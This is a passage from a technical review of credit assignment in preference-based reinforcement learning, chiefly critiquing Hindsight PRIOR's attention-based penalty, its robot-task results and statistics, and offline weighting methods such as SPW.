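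Predicting the returns makes the problem worse. With the true returns, every new fit would give 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With predicted returns, the next round of shares starts from 0.6 and 0.4, and each fit shrinks the gap between A and B to a fifth of its previous size.

| Segment | True return | After one fit | After two fits | After three fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.504 |
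| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.496 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

These figures leave out the Bradley–Terry loss, which acts at the same time and separates A and B again. The penalty itself does not use the labels. A reward of zero at every step satisfies it, because the predicted return and all the shares are then zero. This may be why Verma and Metcalf's agent learned nothing when they made the penalty very strong. They interpreted the result as evidence that concentrating reward on important states is not enough to train a policy.

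The inflated reward for x also creates a loop like the one in CliffWalking. An agent that can return to x or stay there collects 0.4 on every visit, so ten visits give a total learned reward of 4, while their true reward is 0.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) considered tasks without discounting in which each action has only one possible outcome. If some loop of this kind has a positive learned return, the best policy under the learned reward never finishes the task, because repeating the loop keeps adding reward. It always finishes if every loop has a negative return. The researchers ran 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid tasks, comparing an agent that maximised the sum of the learned values with one that took the action with the highest value in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs,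 and in 73 of those the sign of the highest loop return correctly predicted which did better. The preference model weighted all steps equally, so uneven credit is only one possible source of such loops.

### The zero point decides which step looks best

Subtracting the same number from every step's reward leaves comparisons between equally long segments unchanged, but it changes each step's share of the return. Suppose a segment has rewards (2, 0) and importance weights (0.8, 0.2). Its return is 2, so the shares are 1.6 and 0.4, and the heavily weighted first step gets the larger reward. Subtracting 2 from every step's reward in the task changes the segment's rewards to (0, −2) and its return to −2. The shares become −1.6 and −0.4, so the first step now gets the smaller reward even though its weight is the same.

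In longer segments, a small offset can easily turn a positive return negative. Subtracting 0.1 per step over 50 steps lowers the return by 5. Equal weights avoid the problem because the shares change by exactly as much as the rewards. In the two-step example, the shares go from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and their distance from the rewards doesn't change.

The penalty depends on the constant offset added to the rewards. The mean squared distance between rewards and shares is 0.16 for (2, 0) and 2.56 for (0, −2), which are the same rewards shifted down by 2. Adding two thirds to both steps of (2, 0) reduces the distance to zero, because the rewards 2.67 and 0.67 are in the same 4-to-1 ratio as the weights. The importance weights therefore help determine the zero point, which the labels do not fix, even though the weights contain no information about it.

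A constant shift in the reward matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. *Models of human preference* gives the example of a grid task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If a shift turns the −1 into +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible, yet the predicted preferences between equally long segments stay the same. The shift is harmless when all episodes have the same length, and the paper suggests that this may be one reason why researchers so often fix the length. To address the problem another way, Knox and colleagues included segments that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each further step. This moved the highest learned value in each state significantly closer to zero, though not all the way.

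A weighted Bradley–Terry model whose weights sum to one within each segment, like that of Gao and colleagues, avoids the reversal. Adding a constant to every step's reward raises every segment's weighted return by that constant, even if the segments differ in length. The model still leaves the reward's zero point undetermined, but it never multiplies an arbitrary total by uneven weights.

### A good segment cannot contain a bad step

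Importance weights are never negative, so all the shares of a segment have the same sign as its predicted return. Suppose a robot places an object well, which is worth 3, and then knocks something over, which is worth −1. The weights are 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because the mistake has more effect on what happens next. The return is 2, so the shares are 0.6 and 1.4, and the penalty pulls the reward for the mistake above the reward for the success.

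Verma and Metcalf write that a state's importance for predicting the future does not equal its value under the target reward, so they redistribute the return instead of using the attention weights directly as rewards. Multiplying the weights by the return gives the shares a sensible scale, but it cannot give a harmful step a negative share in a segment with a positive total. RUDDER can give such a step a negative share. For example, if its predicted total goes from 0 to 3 and then falls to 2, the shares are 3 and −1.

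Because (0.6, 1.4) and (3, −1) have the same total, only segments that contain the accident or the success, but not both, can provide evidence against the wrong division.

A weighted Bradley–Terry model allows both positive and negative rewards within a segment. If a segment contains a success with reward 3 and weight 0.3 and an accident with reward −1 and weight 0.7, its weighted return is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.2. But if the labeller chooses this segment, the update raises the accident's reward 7/3 times as much as the success's. When the labeller rejects a segment containing the accident, the larger weight also lowers the accident's reward faster. The accident ends up with a low reward only if it appears often enough in rejected segments.

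### Weights that the labeller does not share

The weighted model has a different weakness, which appears when the labeller adds up the steps evenly. Suppose every segment contains one step of kind u, with a weight of 0.1, and one step of kind v, with a weight of 0.9. To reproduce the labeller's choices exactly, the model needs

0.1 × (learned reward of u) + 0.9 × (learned reward of v) = true reward of u + true reward of v,

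apart from a constant that is the same for all segments. The learned reward of u must therefore be 10 times the true one, and that of v only 1.11 times. (Each kind may also have its own constant, which cancels in every comparison.) Differences among u steps are now inflated ninefold relative to differences among v steps.

If doing u well is truly worth 1 and doing v well is worth 2, the learned rewards are 10 and 2.2. A policy that can do only one of them well, and is trained on these rewards without the weights, chooses u and gets half the true reward it could have. Multiplying the learned rewards by the weights during policy training would restore the right values of 1 and 2, but the weights add up to one within a segment, and it isn't obvious what weight a single step in a long episode should get.

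Gao and colleagues' method gives low weights to the steps that least resemble an expert's demonstration. This is awkward because, if the labeller sums rewards evenly, an exact fit exaggerates the rewards of those steps. Learning speed has the opposite effect. For equal true differences, plain gradient descent starting from zero moves the learned reward of u at only a ninth of the speed of v's. Training therefore understates u's reward if it stops early and overstates it if it continues to an exact fit.

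People may weigh some moments of a clip more heavily than others, and the model's weights may match theirs. In that case, training the policy without the weights is correct if the uneven weighting came from how people watched the clips and not from what they wanted.

### An uneven division that keeps the best policies

One uneven division of credit, the optimal advantage, is safe even with a Markovian reward. An action's optimal advantage is its Q-value under the best policy minus the Q-value of the best action in the same state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for all others. Knox and colleagues proved that using the optimal advantage as the reward preserves the set of optimal policies. The highest possible return from any state is zero, and an agent gets it by always choosing an action with zero reward. The agent doesn't need to look ahead, and the result holds for any discount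 factor.

RUDDER's optimal shares offer the same convenience but depend on history, and comparing them with the advantage shows why. The change in the expected outcome from one step to the next combines the quality of the new action, compared with the best alternative, and luck in how the previous action turned out. In the game with position X, the rewards of +0.3 and −0.3 reflected luck alone. The advantage leaves luck out, so it can be a function of the current state and action, but the advantages along a sequence no longer add up to its return.

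Knox and colleagues argue that people judge segments by the quality of the decisions in them, not by the reward collected. If so, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model already learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. In 100 random tasks, with 100,000 error-free labels generated according to this theory, an agent learned faster from the approximation than from the true reward. Dividing credit across timesteps in this way requires no importance weights. Weights could reproduce the division only if they were proportional to the size of each mistake and the predicted totals were negative. For example, advantages of (0, −2) need weights of (0, 1). Weights that pick out the decisive successes would divide the credit wrongly.

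The guarantee covers the exact advantage, but the loops in the 1,080 runs arose from approximation errors. The guarantee also depends on how labellers judge, because a scripted labeller that compares total rewards does not produce advantages.

### What the labels can correct

The Bradley–Terry loss opposes any error the penalty causes, to the extent that the error changes a segment's return. In the three-segment example, the returns after one fit are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C. If labellers compare all three pairs many times, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true returns, the loss pushes the reward for g up and the reward for b down, each with a strength of about 0.28. The pushes on x from A and B almost cancel. If the penalty is weak, the returns go back to 1, 0 and 0.3, which restores the correct ranking.

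However, the reward for x need not return to zero. The rewards 0.4 for x, 0.6 for g and −0.4 for b produce the correct totals, so these labels cannot rule them out. Among all rewards with the correct totals, they also give the smallest penalty on A and B. More labels of the same kind therefore correct the ranking but don't remove the loop.

Comparing segments that contain x different numbers of times would remove this error. The segment (x, x) has a learned return of 0.8 and a true return of 0, so a labeller comparing it with C would usually choose C, and training would then lower the learned reward for x. In online training, an agent that exploits the loop produces such segments, which can then go to the labeller. With a fixed dataset, the correction depends on whether the data contain such segments.

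Some errors in the weights cancel even if the labels don't correct them. If x has a weight of 0.8 in half of the segments and 0.2 in the other half, and the weights are unrelated to the segments' returns, its average share is the same as with even weights. Only errors that persist across segments do lasting harm, such as those caused by an importance measure that always favours launch points or accidents.

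Verma and Metcalf's case for the penalty is strongest when labels are few, because a biased guide can then be better than an arbitrary choice. To show this with a simplified calculation, suppose that n labels give an unbiased estimate of one reward with a mean squared error of 4/n, and that a guide gives a value that is off by 1. The table compares the estimate alone, a plain average of the estimate and the guide, and a Bayesian combination that uses the typical size of both errors.

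| Labels | No guide | Guide always counts half | Guide's weight shrinks with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

With 4 labels, the guide halves the error. With 12, the plain average no longer helps, and with 100 its error is more than six times the error without the guide. The Bayesian combination gives the guide half the weight with 4 labels, a quarter with 12, and under 4% with 100.

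### A fixed penalty does not fade

Verma and Metcalf call their importance weights a prior, but the penalty built from them does not behave like a prior in Bayesian statistics. Their loss is

L = average over labelled pairs of (preference loss + λ × penalty),

where λ is a constant that they choose to put the two terms on the same scale. Both terms are averages over the same pairs, so their relative strength is the same after 10,000 labels as after 100. In effect, every new label arrives with its own new piece of evidence for the importance weights. A Bayesian prior enters once, however many labels there are. Written as an average, the corresponding loss is

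L = average preference loss + (1/n) × (−log prior),

and the second term shrinks towards zero as the number of labels n grows. Verma and Metcalf used λ = 1,000 for all their robot-arm tasks, although the number of labels in these tasks ranged from 400 to 10,000. If the importance weights are wrong in a way that the true reward cannot match, the bias remains at any budget.

The penalty's influence relative to the preference loss can grow even further as training goes on. If the labeller never errs, the gap between the returns of a pair can keep growing, and the size of the preference loss's gradient with respect to that gap falls from 0.12 at a gap of 2 to 0.002 at a gap of 6. The penalty, meanwhile, grows with the square of the rewards. Gao and colleagues tried their own weights both in a penalty of this kind and inside the preference model. The penalty gave poorer results, which they attributed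 to a conflict with the preference loss.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in 2017 by using the data to choose the strength of a penalty. Their penalty was on large network weights and was unrelated to credit assignment. They held back about 37% of the labels from each reward network and adjusted the penalty so that the loss on those labels stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. As labels accumulate, a network overfits less, so a weaker penalty is enough to stay in that range. The same rule could set λ, or an experimenter could divide λ by the number of labels.

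Neither remedy applies to the weighted Bradley–Terry model, because its weights are part of the assumption about how the labeller chooses. If that assumption is wrong, more labels only bring the fitted reward closer to a wrong answer, such as the ninefold distortion in the example with u and v.

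## Online experiments with a world model's attention

Verma and Metcalf tested their penalty in online training, where the agent keeps producing new behaviour for the labeller to compare. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR (short for "prior on reward"), had a higher average score than four other preference-based algorithms on two sets of simulated robot tasks. How much of that gain can be attributed to uneven credit depends on what the score measures and which effects the control experiments can separate.

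### PEBBLE, the base algorithm

Hindsight PRIOR adds one term to the loss of PEBBLE, an algorithm that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021. PEBBLE was still a common starting point in 2025, when *PRIMT* built on it.

PEBBLE first trains the agent without labels to maximise the entropy of the states it visits, spreading its visits widely so that the labeller has varied behaviour to compare from the start. Once labels arrive, the policy learns with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which can reuse experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. PEBBLE keeps this experience in a replay buffer and recomputes all the stored rewards after each refit of the reward network, because the old rewards are then out of date. A change in how the network divides credit therefore affects all the experience the agent learns from.

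In Verma and Metcalf's experiments, the agent acted at random for 1,000 steps and explored for another 9,000 before training on the learned reward. Verma and Metcalf compared Hindsight PRIOR with plain PEBBLE and three extensions of it from 2022. SURF adds pairs that the reward network has labelled itself to the labelled set. RUNE has the agent explore where the learned reward is most uncertain. MRN adjusts the reward network according to how well the agent's Q-values agree with the preference labels.

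### From attention to a penalty

The world model is a transformer that reads a segment as a sequence of states and actions and predicts the next state. Verma and Metcalf adapted it from a 2023 model for Atari games that also predicted rewards. They removed the reward prediction because the reward function is still changing while the world model trains. An encoder first compresses each state into 32 numbers. The encoder trains during the exploration phase and then stays fixed, while the transformer continues to train on the replay buffer, with an update every 2,000 steps. The method needs no extra environment steps, but it also trains the world model on unlabelled behaviour, which plain PEBBLE uses only to train the policy.

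To weight the steps of a labelled segment, the method feeds them to the transformer one at a time and records the attention behind the final prediction. The importance weight of step t is

αₜ = (1/L) Σₗ (attention to state sₜ in layer l + attention to action aₜ in layer l),

where L is the number of layers. Suppose a model has two layers. If the first gives 0.1 to a step's state and 0.2 to its action, and the second gives 0.2 and 0.3, the weight of the step is 0.4. Multiplied by the segment's predicted return, this weight gives the step's target for the squared-error penalty.

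The penalty strength λ was 1,000 on the robot-arm tasks and 5 on the locomotion tasks. Suppose every learned reward in a 50-step segment is 0.1, and the weights average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The predicted return is then 5, so the targets have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the mean squared difference is 0.0025. Multiplied by 1,000, this is 2.5, more than three times the preference loss of a coin-flip prediction (0.69). Multiplied by 5, it is about 0.01, which would hardly affect training. The penalty grows with the square of the rewards, so on the locomotion tasks it could matter only if the learned rewards were much larger or the attention much more uneven than in this example. Verma and Metcalf do not report the size of the rewards or the unevenness of the attention, and apart from one extreme setting they did not vary λ.

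### What the attention is supposed to measure

The method assumes that the steps most useful for predicting the future are the ones that best summarise a segment, and that people judge a segment by those steps. Verma and Metcalf cite psychological work on selective attention in support. In their conclusion, they nonetheless list the second assumption as a limitation, because a state the world model weights heavily may not matter to a given person, and people may disagree about which states matter. They add in an appendix that they do not expect the attention to match a person's reward function, only to pick out "critical events".

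The experiments could not test whether people judge this way, because the labeller was a script that added up the true rewards of all the steps. The script had no selective attention for the world model to imitate, so if the weights helped, they must have done so for another reason. For example, they may have tended to be larger on steps where the true reward was unusually high, or the penalty may have made the reward network's training more stable.

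It is also uncertain whether the states that matter for prediction are the ones that matter for the task. In the robot experiments, the world model received the simulator's internal state rather than camera images. If such a state is complete, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a perfect predictor could ignore the rest of the segment and its attention might fall mostly on the last step. Verma and Metcalf recognised this issue and checked whether the model attended to earlier steps, which it did for launch points in Montezuma's Revenge. They also report a "significant overlap" between the two kinds of state in Atari games and robot-arm tasks. But they judged this by eye, and the one attention map they published comes from Montezuma's Revenge, which is not among the nine tasks in their main comparison.

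### The 2022 version

An earlier version, in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), used the same kind of attention with a different justification. It defined important states as those the policy visits often, and treated attention as a substitute for counting visits. A state can be common without being decisive, so the two justifications may point to different steps.

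The penalty was also different. It was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights and the softmax of the segment's rewards, which exponentiates the rewards and scales them to add up to one. This divergence is zero only when the two sets of numbers are equal, so a step with a weight of 0.6 must have a reward ln 6, or 1.79, higher than a step with a weight of 0.1 for the penalty to be zero. This holds in rejected segments as much as in preferred ones, so the penalty treats attention as a direct measure of value. The 2024 version removes that assumption by multiplying the weights by the predicted return, but this makes the penalty depend on the reward's zero point. The older penalty doesn't depend on it, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the softmax unchanged.

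The 2022 version had a second penalty, which the later version dropped. A separate network took both segments as input and predicted the label, and the gradients of its prediction showed which steps had influenced it. This was meant to handle cases in which a segment is preferred only because something bad happened in the other one.

In the test, the agent had to walk from the upper left corner of an 8×8 grid to the lower right. The scripted labeller preferred segments that stayed closer to the goal on average. With segments of eight steps, the new method used 40 comparisons to learn a suitable reward and a policy that reached the goal, while PEBBLE needed more than 96. With segments of three or five steps, both methods failed.

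After 40 comparisons, PEBBLE's reward ranked the cells correctly but was positive everywhere, which gives an agent an incentive to stay away from the goal. The new method's reward was negative everywhere, as it should be. Neither the labels nor the two penalties fix the reward's zero point, so the correct sign must have come about indirectly, perhaps through the network's output limits of −1 and 1.

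When Verma and Metcalf forced the rewards of both methods to be negative, both agents learned the optimal policy, so better credit did not improve the final result. It did bring the learned reward closer to the true one. The distance between them, measured by comparing returns under the two rewards, was 0.54 for the new method and 0.82 for PEBBLE. The 2024 experiments did not compare learned and true rewards in this way.

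### What "reward recovery" means

The 2024 abstract claims that Hindsight PRIOR recovers more reward than earlier methods. This refers to the behaviour of the policy. The score for the locomotion tasks is

score = (1/T) Σₜ (true reward of the preference-trained agent at step t / true reward of the reference agent at step t),

where T is the number of training steps. The reference agent is trained by SAC directly on the true reward. For the robot-arm tasks, success in reaching the goal takes the place of the reward. The learned reward appears nowhere in the formula except through its effect on the agent.

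Because the score averages over all of training, it reflects both how fast an agent learns and how good its final policy is. Suppose the reference agent always succeeds, and two other agents fail every time at first and then succeed every time. If one starts succeeding after 30% of training and the other after 40%, they score 0.7 and 0.6, although their final policies are equally good. In a run of 500,000 steps, a difference of 0.1 could mean only that one agent started succeeding 50,000 steps earlier.

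### The results by task

The robot-arm tasks came from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated manipulation problems, and the locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Segments had 50 steps, and the total number of labels ranged from 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. Each score is an average over five random seeds.

| Task | MRN | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
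| Window open | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Door open | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Drawer open | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Sweep into | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Button press | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Door unlock | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| **MetaWorld mean** | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Walker walk | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
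| Cheetah run | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped walk | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| **Control Suite mean** | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score on all six MetaWorld tasks, beating the best competitor by between 0.02 (button press) and 0.10 (window open). Its Control Suite results are less consistent. SURF did better on walker walk, and PEBBLE tied Hindsight PRIOR on quadruped walk. Hindsight PRIOR's advantage over SURF comes entirely from cheetah run, since SURF averages 0.65 on the other two tasks and Hindsight PRIOR about 0.63. The walker-walk scores don't fit Verma and Metcalf's statement that their method matches or exceeds the baselines on every task.

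The abstract reports gains of 20% on MetaWorld and 15% on the Control Suite. These match the gains over the average of the four baselines, which is 0.55 on MetaWorld and 0.51 on the Control Suite. Over the strongest baseline, the gains are 18% and 7%.

### Whether the differences are statistically significant

Verma and Metcalf report that all the gains are significant at the 5% level under a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between two methods across tasks is large compared with the scatter of those differences. However, their figures do not match the number of tasks in the tables. For MetaWorld against PEBBLE they give t = 3.92 and p = 0.006, which requires eight pairs of scores, but the tables have six tasks. For the Control Suite they give t = 3.47 and p = 0.008, which requires nine pairs, but the tables have three tasks.

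Pooling all nine tasks would give nine pairs, but it does not reproduce the reported Control Suite figures. The pooled t-values are 4.1 against PEBBLE, 3.0 against SURF, 6.2 against RUNE and 5.5 against MRN, while the reported values are 3.5, 2.5, 7.7 and 2.4. The tests may have included tasks or label budgets that the tables omit, but the paper does not explain the numbers. The next table compares the reported p-values with those from the same test on the published task scores.

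| Compared with | MetaWorld, reported | MetaWorld, six tasks | Control Suite, reported | Control Suite, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| SURF | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.64 |
| RUNE | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00006 | 0.06 |
| MRN | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.19 |

The MetaWorld result still holds after the recalculation, but the Control Suite result doesn't, although a test with only three tasks can detect little. A better analysis would use each seed's scores, which the paper does not list.

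### Fewer labels or fewer steps

Verma and Metcalf also report that their method reached a success rate of at least 80% on MetaWorld with "as little as half" the feedback of the baselines. The conference abstract omits "as little as" and gives the figure as half the data.

This estimate comes from learning curves. Every method received the same number of labels on the same schedule, so an agent that reached a given success rate earlier had also used fewer labels by then. On door open, for example, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps, while the slower agent took about 550,000. But the faster agent had also used fewer environment steps, so the experiment can't show which saving mattered. An agent might learn faster because its reward network needed fewer comparisons, or because the same comparisons produced a reward that was easier to optimise. Training each method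 with several label budgets and the same number of steps would separate these explanations. The grid experiment of 2022 varied the number of comparisons, but on a far simpler task.

The feedback schedule further complicates the comparison on walker walk. Verma and Metcalf write that feedback arrived every 5,000 steps, but their settings list 20,000 steps for this task, and their example has 10 labels by step 30,000 and 20 by step 50,000. At that rate, a budget of 100 labels would run out at about step 210,000 of 500,000. A persistent error in the importance weights would do the most harm after that point, because no new labels could correct the reward the agent was optimising.

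### Controls for the division of credit

A penalty can help for reasons unrelated to credit, such as stabilizing the network or giving it information about how the environment works. Verma and Metcalf therefore ran several variants of their method. They compared most of them using learning curves, without summary scores.

The most informative variant gives every step an equal share of the predicted return. The penalty then becomes the variance of the learned rewards within the segment, the same quantity that Ren and colleagues' random sampling penalises when returns are observed. This variant performed about as well as PEBBLE, and slightly better on some tasks, while Hindsight PRIOR learned faster than both. Adding a squared-error term or smoothing the rewards therefore doesn't explain the gain by itself. Smoothing may have done so little because the plain model's rewards were already fairly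 flat within each segment, as Gao and colleagues found in an offline task. It is unclear from the paper whether the uniform variant had its own λ, and the two penalties may work best at different strengths.

A comparison with uniform shares cannot show whether the attention picked the right steps. The natural control is to shuffle the attention weights within each segment, which keeps them just as uneven but breaks their connection to particular steps. Verma and Metcalf did not run this control. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used a comparable check for a different kind of prior knowledge. Its method adds a learned correction to a rough hand-made reward, such as the negative distance between an object and its target. One test replaced the hand-made reward with random values of the same scale as the correction.

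Another variant, meant to make the weights more uneven, rescales the attention weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, then applies a softmax. Verma and Metcalf describe this as amplifying the attention, and found that it performed about as well as the original. But the formula always makes the largest weight e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, which is flatter. Only weights with a smaller ratio than 2.7 become more uneven. For example, 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. In a 50-step segment, no step can end up with more than about 2.6 times its even share. Since Verma and Metcalf don't report how uneven the original weights were, the experiment may have tested either sharper or flatter credit. If the original weights were strongly peaked, the result would mean that much milder differences in credit work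 about as well.

### Controls for knowledge of the environment

Hindsight PRIOR indirectly gives the reward network information about the environment's dynamics, meaning how states follow from one another. Verma and Metcalf tested whether this alone explains the gain by replacing the penalty with a bisimulation loss, which does not divide a segment's return among its timesteps. Under bisimulation, two states are similar if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. The loss trains the reward network's internal representation so that the distance between two states matches the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between their predicted successors.

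The bisimulation variant improved only marginally on PEBBLE and remained behind Hindsight PRIOR. Verma and Metcalf conclude that knowledge of the dynamics explains part of the gain but not all of it. That is reasonable for this loss, but the variant had to learn the dynamics through an extra output of the reward network, whereas Hindsight PRIOR used a separate transformer trained on all of the agent's experience. Using the transformer's compressed states as input to the reward network would have given both methods the same knowledge of the dynamics.

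Verma and Metcalf also combined Hindsight PRIOR with SURF. The combination beat both PEBBLE and SURF but did not improve on Hindsight PRIOR alone. The two methods may address the same problem, since both use unlabelled behaviour to make better use of a small number of labels.

### Wrong labels

On the window open task, Verma and Metcalf had the scripted labeller give the wrong answer in 10%, 20% or 40% of cases. Hindsight PRIOR did better than PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20% wrong labels it still did better than PEBBLE with no wrong labels.

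This is a substantial effect, because an answer that is wrong 20% of the time conveys at most 28% as much information as a reliable one, and an answer that is wrong 40% of the time at most 3%. The penalty does not depend directly on which segment the labeller chose, so it gives the reward network some guidance that wrong labels cannot directly corrupt. It could also work simply by stopping the network from fitting the errors too closely, as many penalties do. Testing the uniform variant with the same wrong labels would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test. Window open also had the second-largest advantage over PEBBLE when the labels were correct, so the benefit may be smaller on other tasks.

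### Longer segments

If dividing credit is the main difficulty, longer segments should increase that difficulty, and a method that divides credit well should have a larger advantage on them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who compare whole trajectories, suspect that credit assignment caused the noise in their results. Verma and Metcalf increased the segment length from 50 to 200 steps and lengthened the world model's input sequence to match. Their method performed consistently at both lengths, and PEBBLE followed a similar trend.

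They take this as evidence that the attention still finds important states in long segments. But plain PEBBLE, which has no credit assignment, also coped with the longer segments, and the gap did not clearly widen as expected. As in other comparisons of segment length, a label on 200 steps covers four times as much behaviour as a label on 50, which could hide a loss from harder credit assignment.

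### Penalty without preferences

In the last control, a run with a very large λ, the agent learned nothing. This shows that the penalty cannot replace the labels, which matters because the world model might otherwise have been supplying information about the task. In their appendix, they take the failure as a sign that the targets are not specific to the task but still mark its critical states.

The experiment does not support the second half of that reading. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the penalty whatever the weights are, so random weights could have led to the same failure. A more useful experiment would raise λ in stages from zero and record the agent's performance at each value. If the weights are informative, performance should rise before it falls.

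### Comparisons in later work

The results above come from the researchers who designed Hindsight PRIOR, and several later papers in the area compare against other methods. *PB²* (2025), an online method that trains a population of agents to produce more varied behaviour for the labeller, compares itself with PEBBLE, RUNE and the newer QPA and RIME. It presents these as the main strategies for choosing what to ask the labeller (sampling from past behaviour, exploring where the reward is uncertain, staying close to the current policy and handling noisy labels) and does not list dividing credit within a segment. *Residual Reward Models* applies its correction to PEBBLE, SURF and MRN. Gao and colleagues, who study credit assignment itself, compare their offline method with five others, including Preference Transformer but not Hindsight PRIOR.

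None of these papers therefore independently tests the 2024 results. Comparing published scores across papers is no substitute, because the experiments can differ even when the tasks have the same names. Taranovic and colleagues use a modified MetaWorld in which the goal and the robot's starting position vary at random and the agent can see the target. *PB²* gives random labels to pairs with nearly equal returns, since people cannot reliably tell such pairs apart, whereas Verma and Metcalf's main experiments use a labeller that always detects the difference.

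## Offline experiments with importance weights and future outcomes

Unlike online training, offline preference-based learning cannot use new segments to correct errors. The experimenter has only a fixed set of reward-free recordings and preference labels for a few hundred pairs of segments. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) both describe the usual procedure as having two stages. The experimenter first fits a reward model to the labelled pairs, then uses it to assign a reward to every step of the unlabelled data and trains a policy on the result.

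Most of the experiments below use implicit Q-learning (IQL) for the second stage. IQL estimates the value only of actions that occur in the dataset, then trains the policy to imitate those actions, with more weight on the better ones.

Two methods use information from outside the labels to decide which steps matter. Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW) uses an expert's demonstration, and Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL) uses the unlabelled recordings. Both papers compare their method with *Preference Transformer*, in which a transformer makes each step's reward depend on the steps before it. A final attention layer over the whole segment then gives the weights for summing these rewards.

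### Weights from the nearest expert step

SPW, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs at least one recording of an expert completing the task. For each step of a labelled segment, a search finds the expert step with the most similar state and action, and records the distance d between the two. The importance weight of step t is

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ),

where the sum runs over all steps of the segment. The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. Suppose the three steps of a segment lie at distances of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 from the demonstration.

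| Temperature τ | Weight of step 1 (distance 0.2) | Weight of step 2 (distance 0.9) | Weight of step 3 (distance 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Infinite | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the weighted Bradley–Terry model with τ = 0.7, the gradient from each label is about seven times as large for the reward of step 1 as for the reward of step 3. Doubling every distance has the same effect as halving τ, so a temperature that works well for one task may work poorly for another whose distances are in different units.

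The weights depend only on the differences between the distances, so they would be the same if all three steps were 5 units further from the demonstration. They show which steps of a segment look most like the expert's, not whether the whole segment does. The preference label determines whether rewards go up or down, so in a rejected segment the reward falls most at the most expert-like step.

For example, suppose a failed attempt has 50 steps, one at a distance of 0.2 and the rest at 1.6. At τ = 0.7, the one good step has a weight of 0.13. In a successful attempt whose 50 steps are all at 0.2, each step has a weight of 0.02. The good step in the failure therefore loses more than six times as much as each step in the success gains. Expert-like steps as a group still gain more than they lose, because they have all the weight in the success and only 13% of it in the failure.

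### The reward curves

SPW is a response to the nearly flat rewards that the standard model learned on the box-closing task. Gao and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry loss for the flatness, but segment length may also play a part. Raising every reward in a 50-step segment by 0.04 raises its return by 2, which is enough for a predicted preference probability of 88%, so no single step has to stand out. SPW's weights add up to one, so its weighted return is an average, and the same gap in return requires rewards that differ by about 2 at the steps with most of the weight.

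On the box-closing task, *Preference Transformer*'s curve varied more than the standard model's but was still far from the true reward. SPW's curve followed the true reward closely in the segments that Gao and colleagues plotted.

They also compared histograms of the rewards on a task in which the robot unplugs a peg. More than 40% of the steps have a true reward below 0.05. The standard model put most of its rewards around 0.4 to 0.5, while SPW reproduced the skewed shape but gave high rewards to somewhat too many steps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 0.48 for SPW and 4.46 for the standard model. A histogram cannot show whether the right steps got the high rewards, because shuffling the true rewards among the steps would give a divergence of zero. The plotted curves do show this, but only for a few selected segments.

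### Results with 100 and 200 labels

The main tests used eight robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. The data came from the replay buffers of online agents, and the single demonstration from a policy trained with SAC. Gao and colleagues drew the labelled segments at random and ran every method with five seeds.

They compared SPW with the standard unweighted model and four other methods: OPRL, Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), LiRE and Preference Transformer. OPRL trains several reward networks and collects labels where their predictions disagree. IPL learns values directly, without a reward model. LiRE collects rankings of several segments instead of comparisons between pairs, and replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear function. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations, for the standard model, SPW and LiRE, the strongest competitor on average.

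| Task | Standard, 100 labels | LiRE, 100 labels | SPW, 100 labels | Standard, 200 labels | LiRE, 200 labels | SPW, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg unplug | 32.8 ± 14 | 34.8 ± 23 | 45.2 ± 15 | 28.4 ± 13 | 39.6 ± 23 | 63.2 ± 15 |
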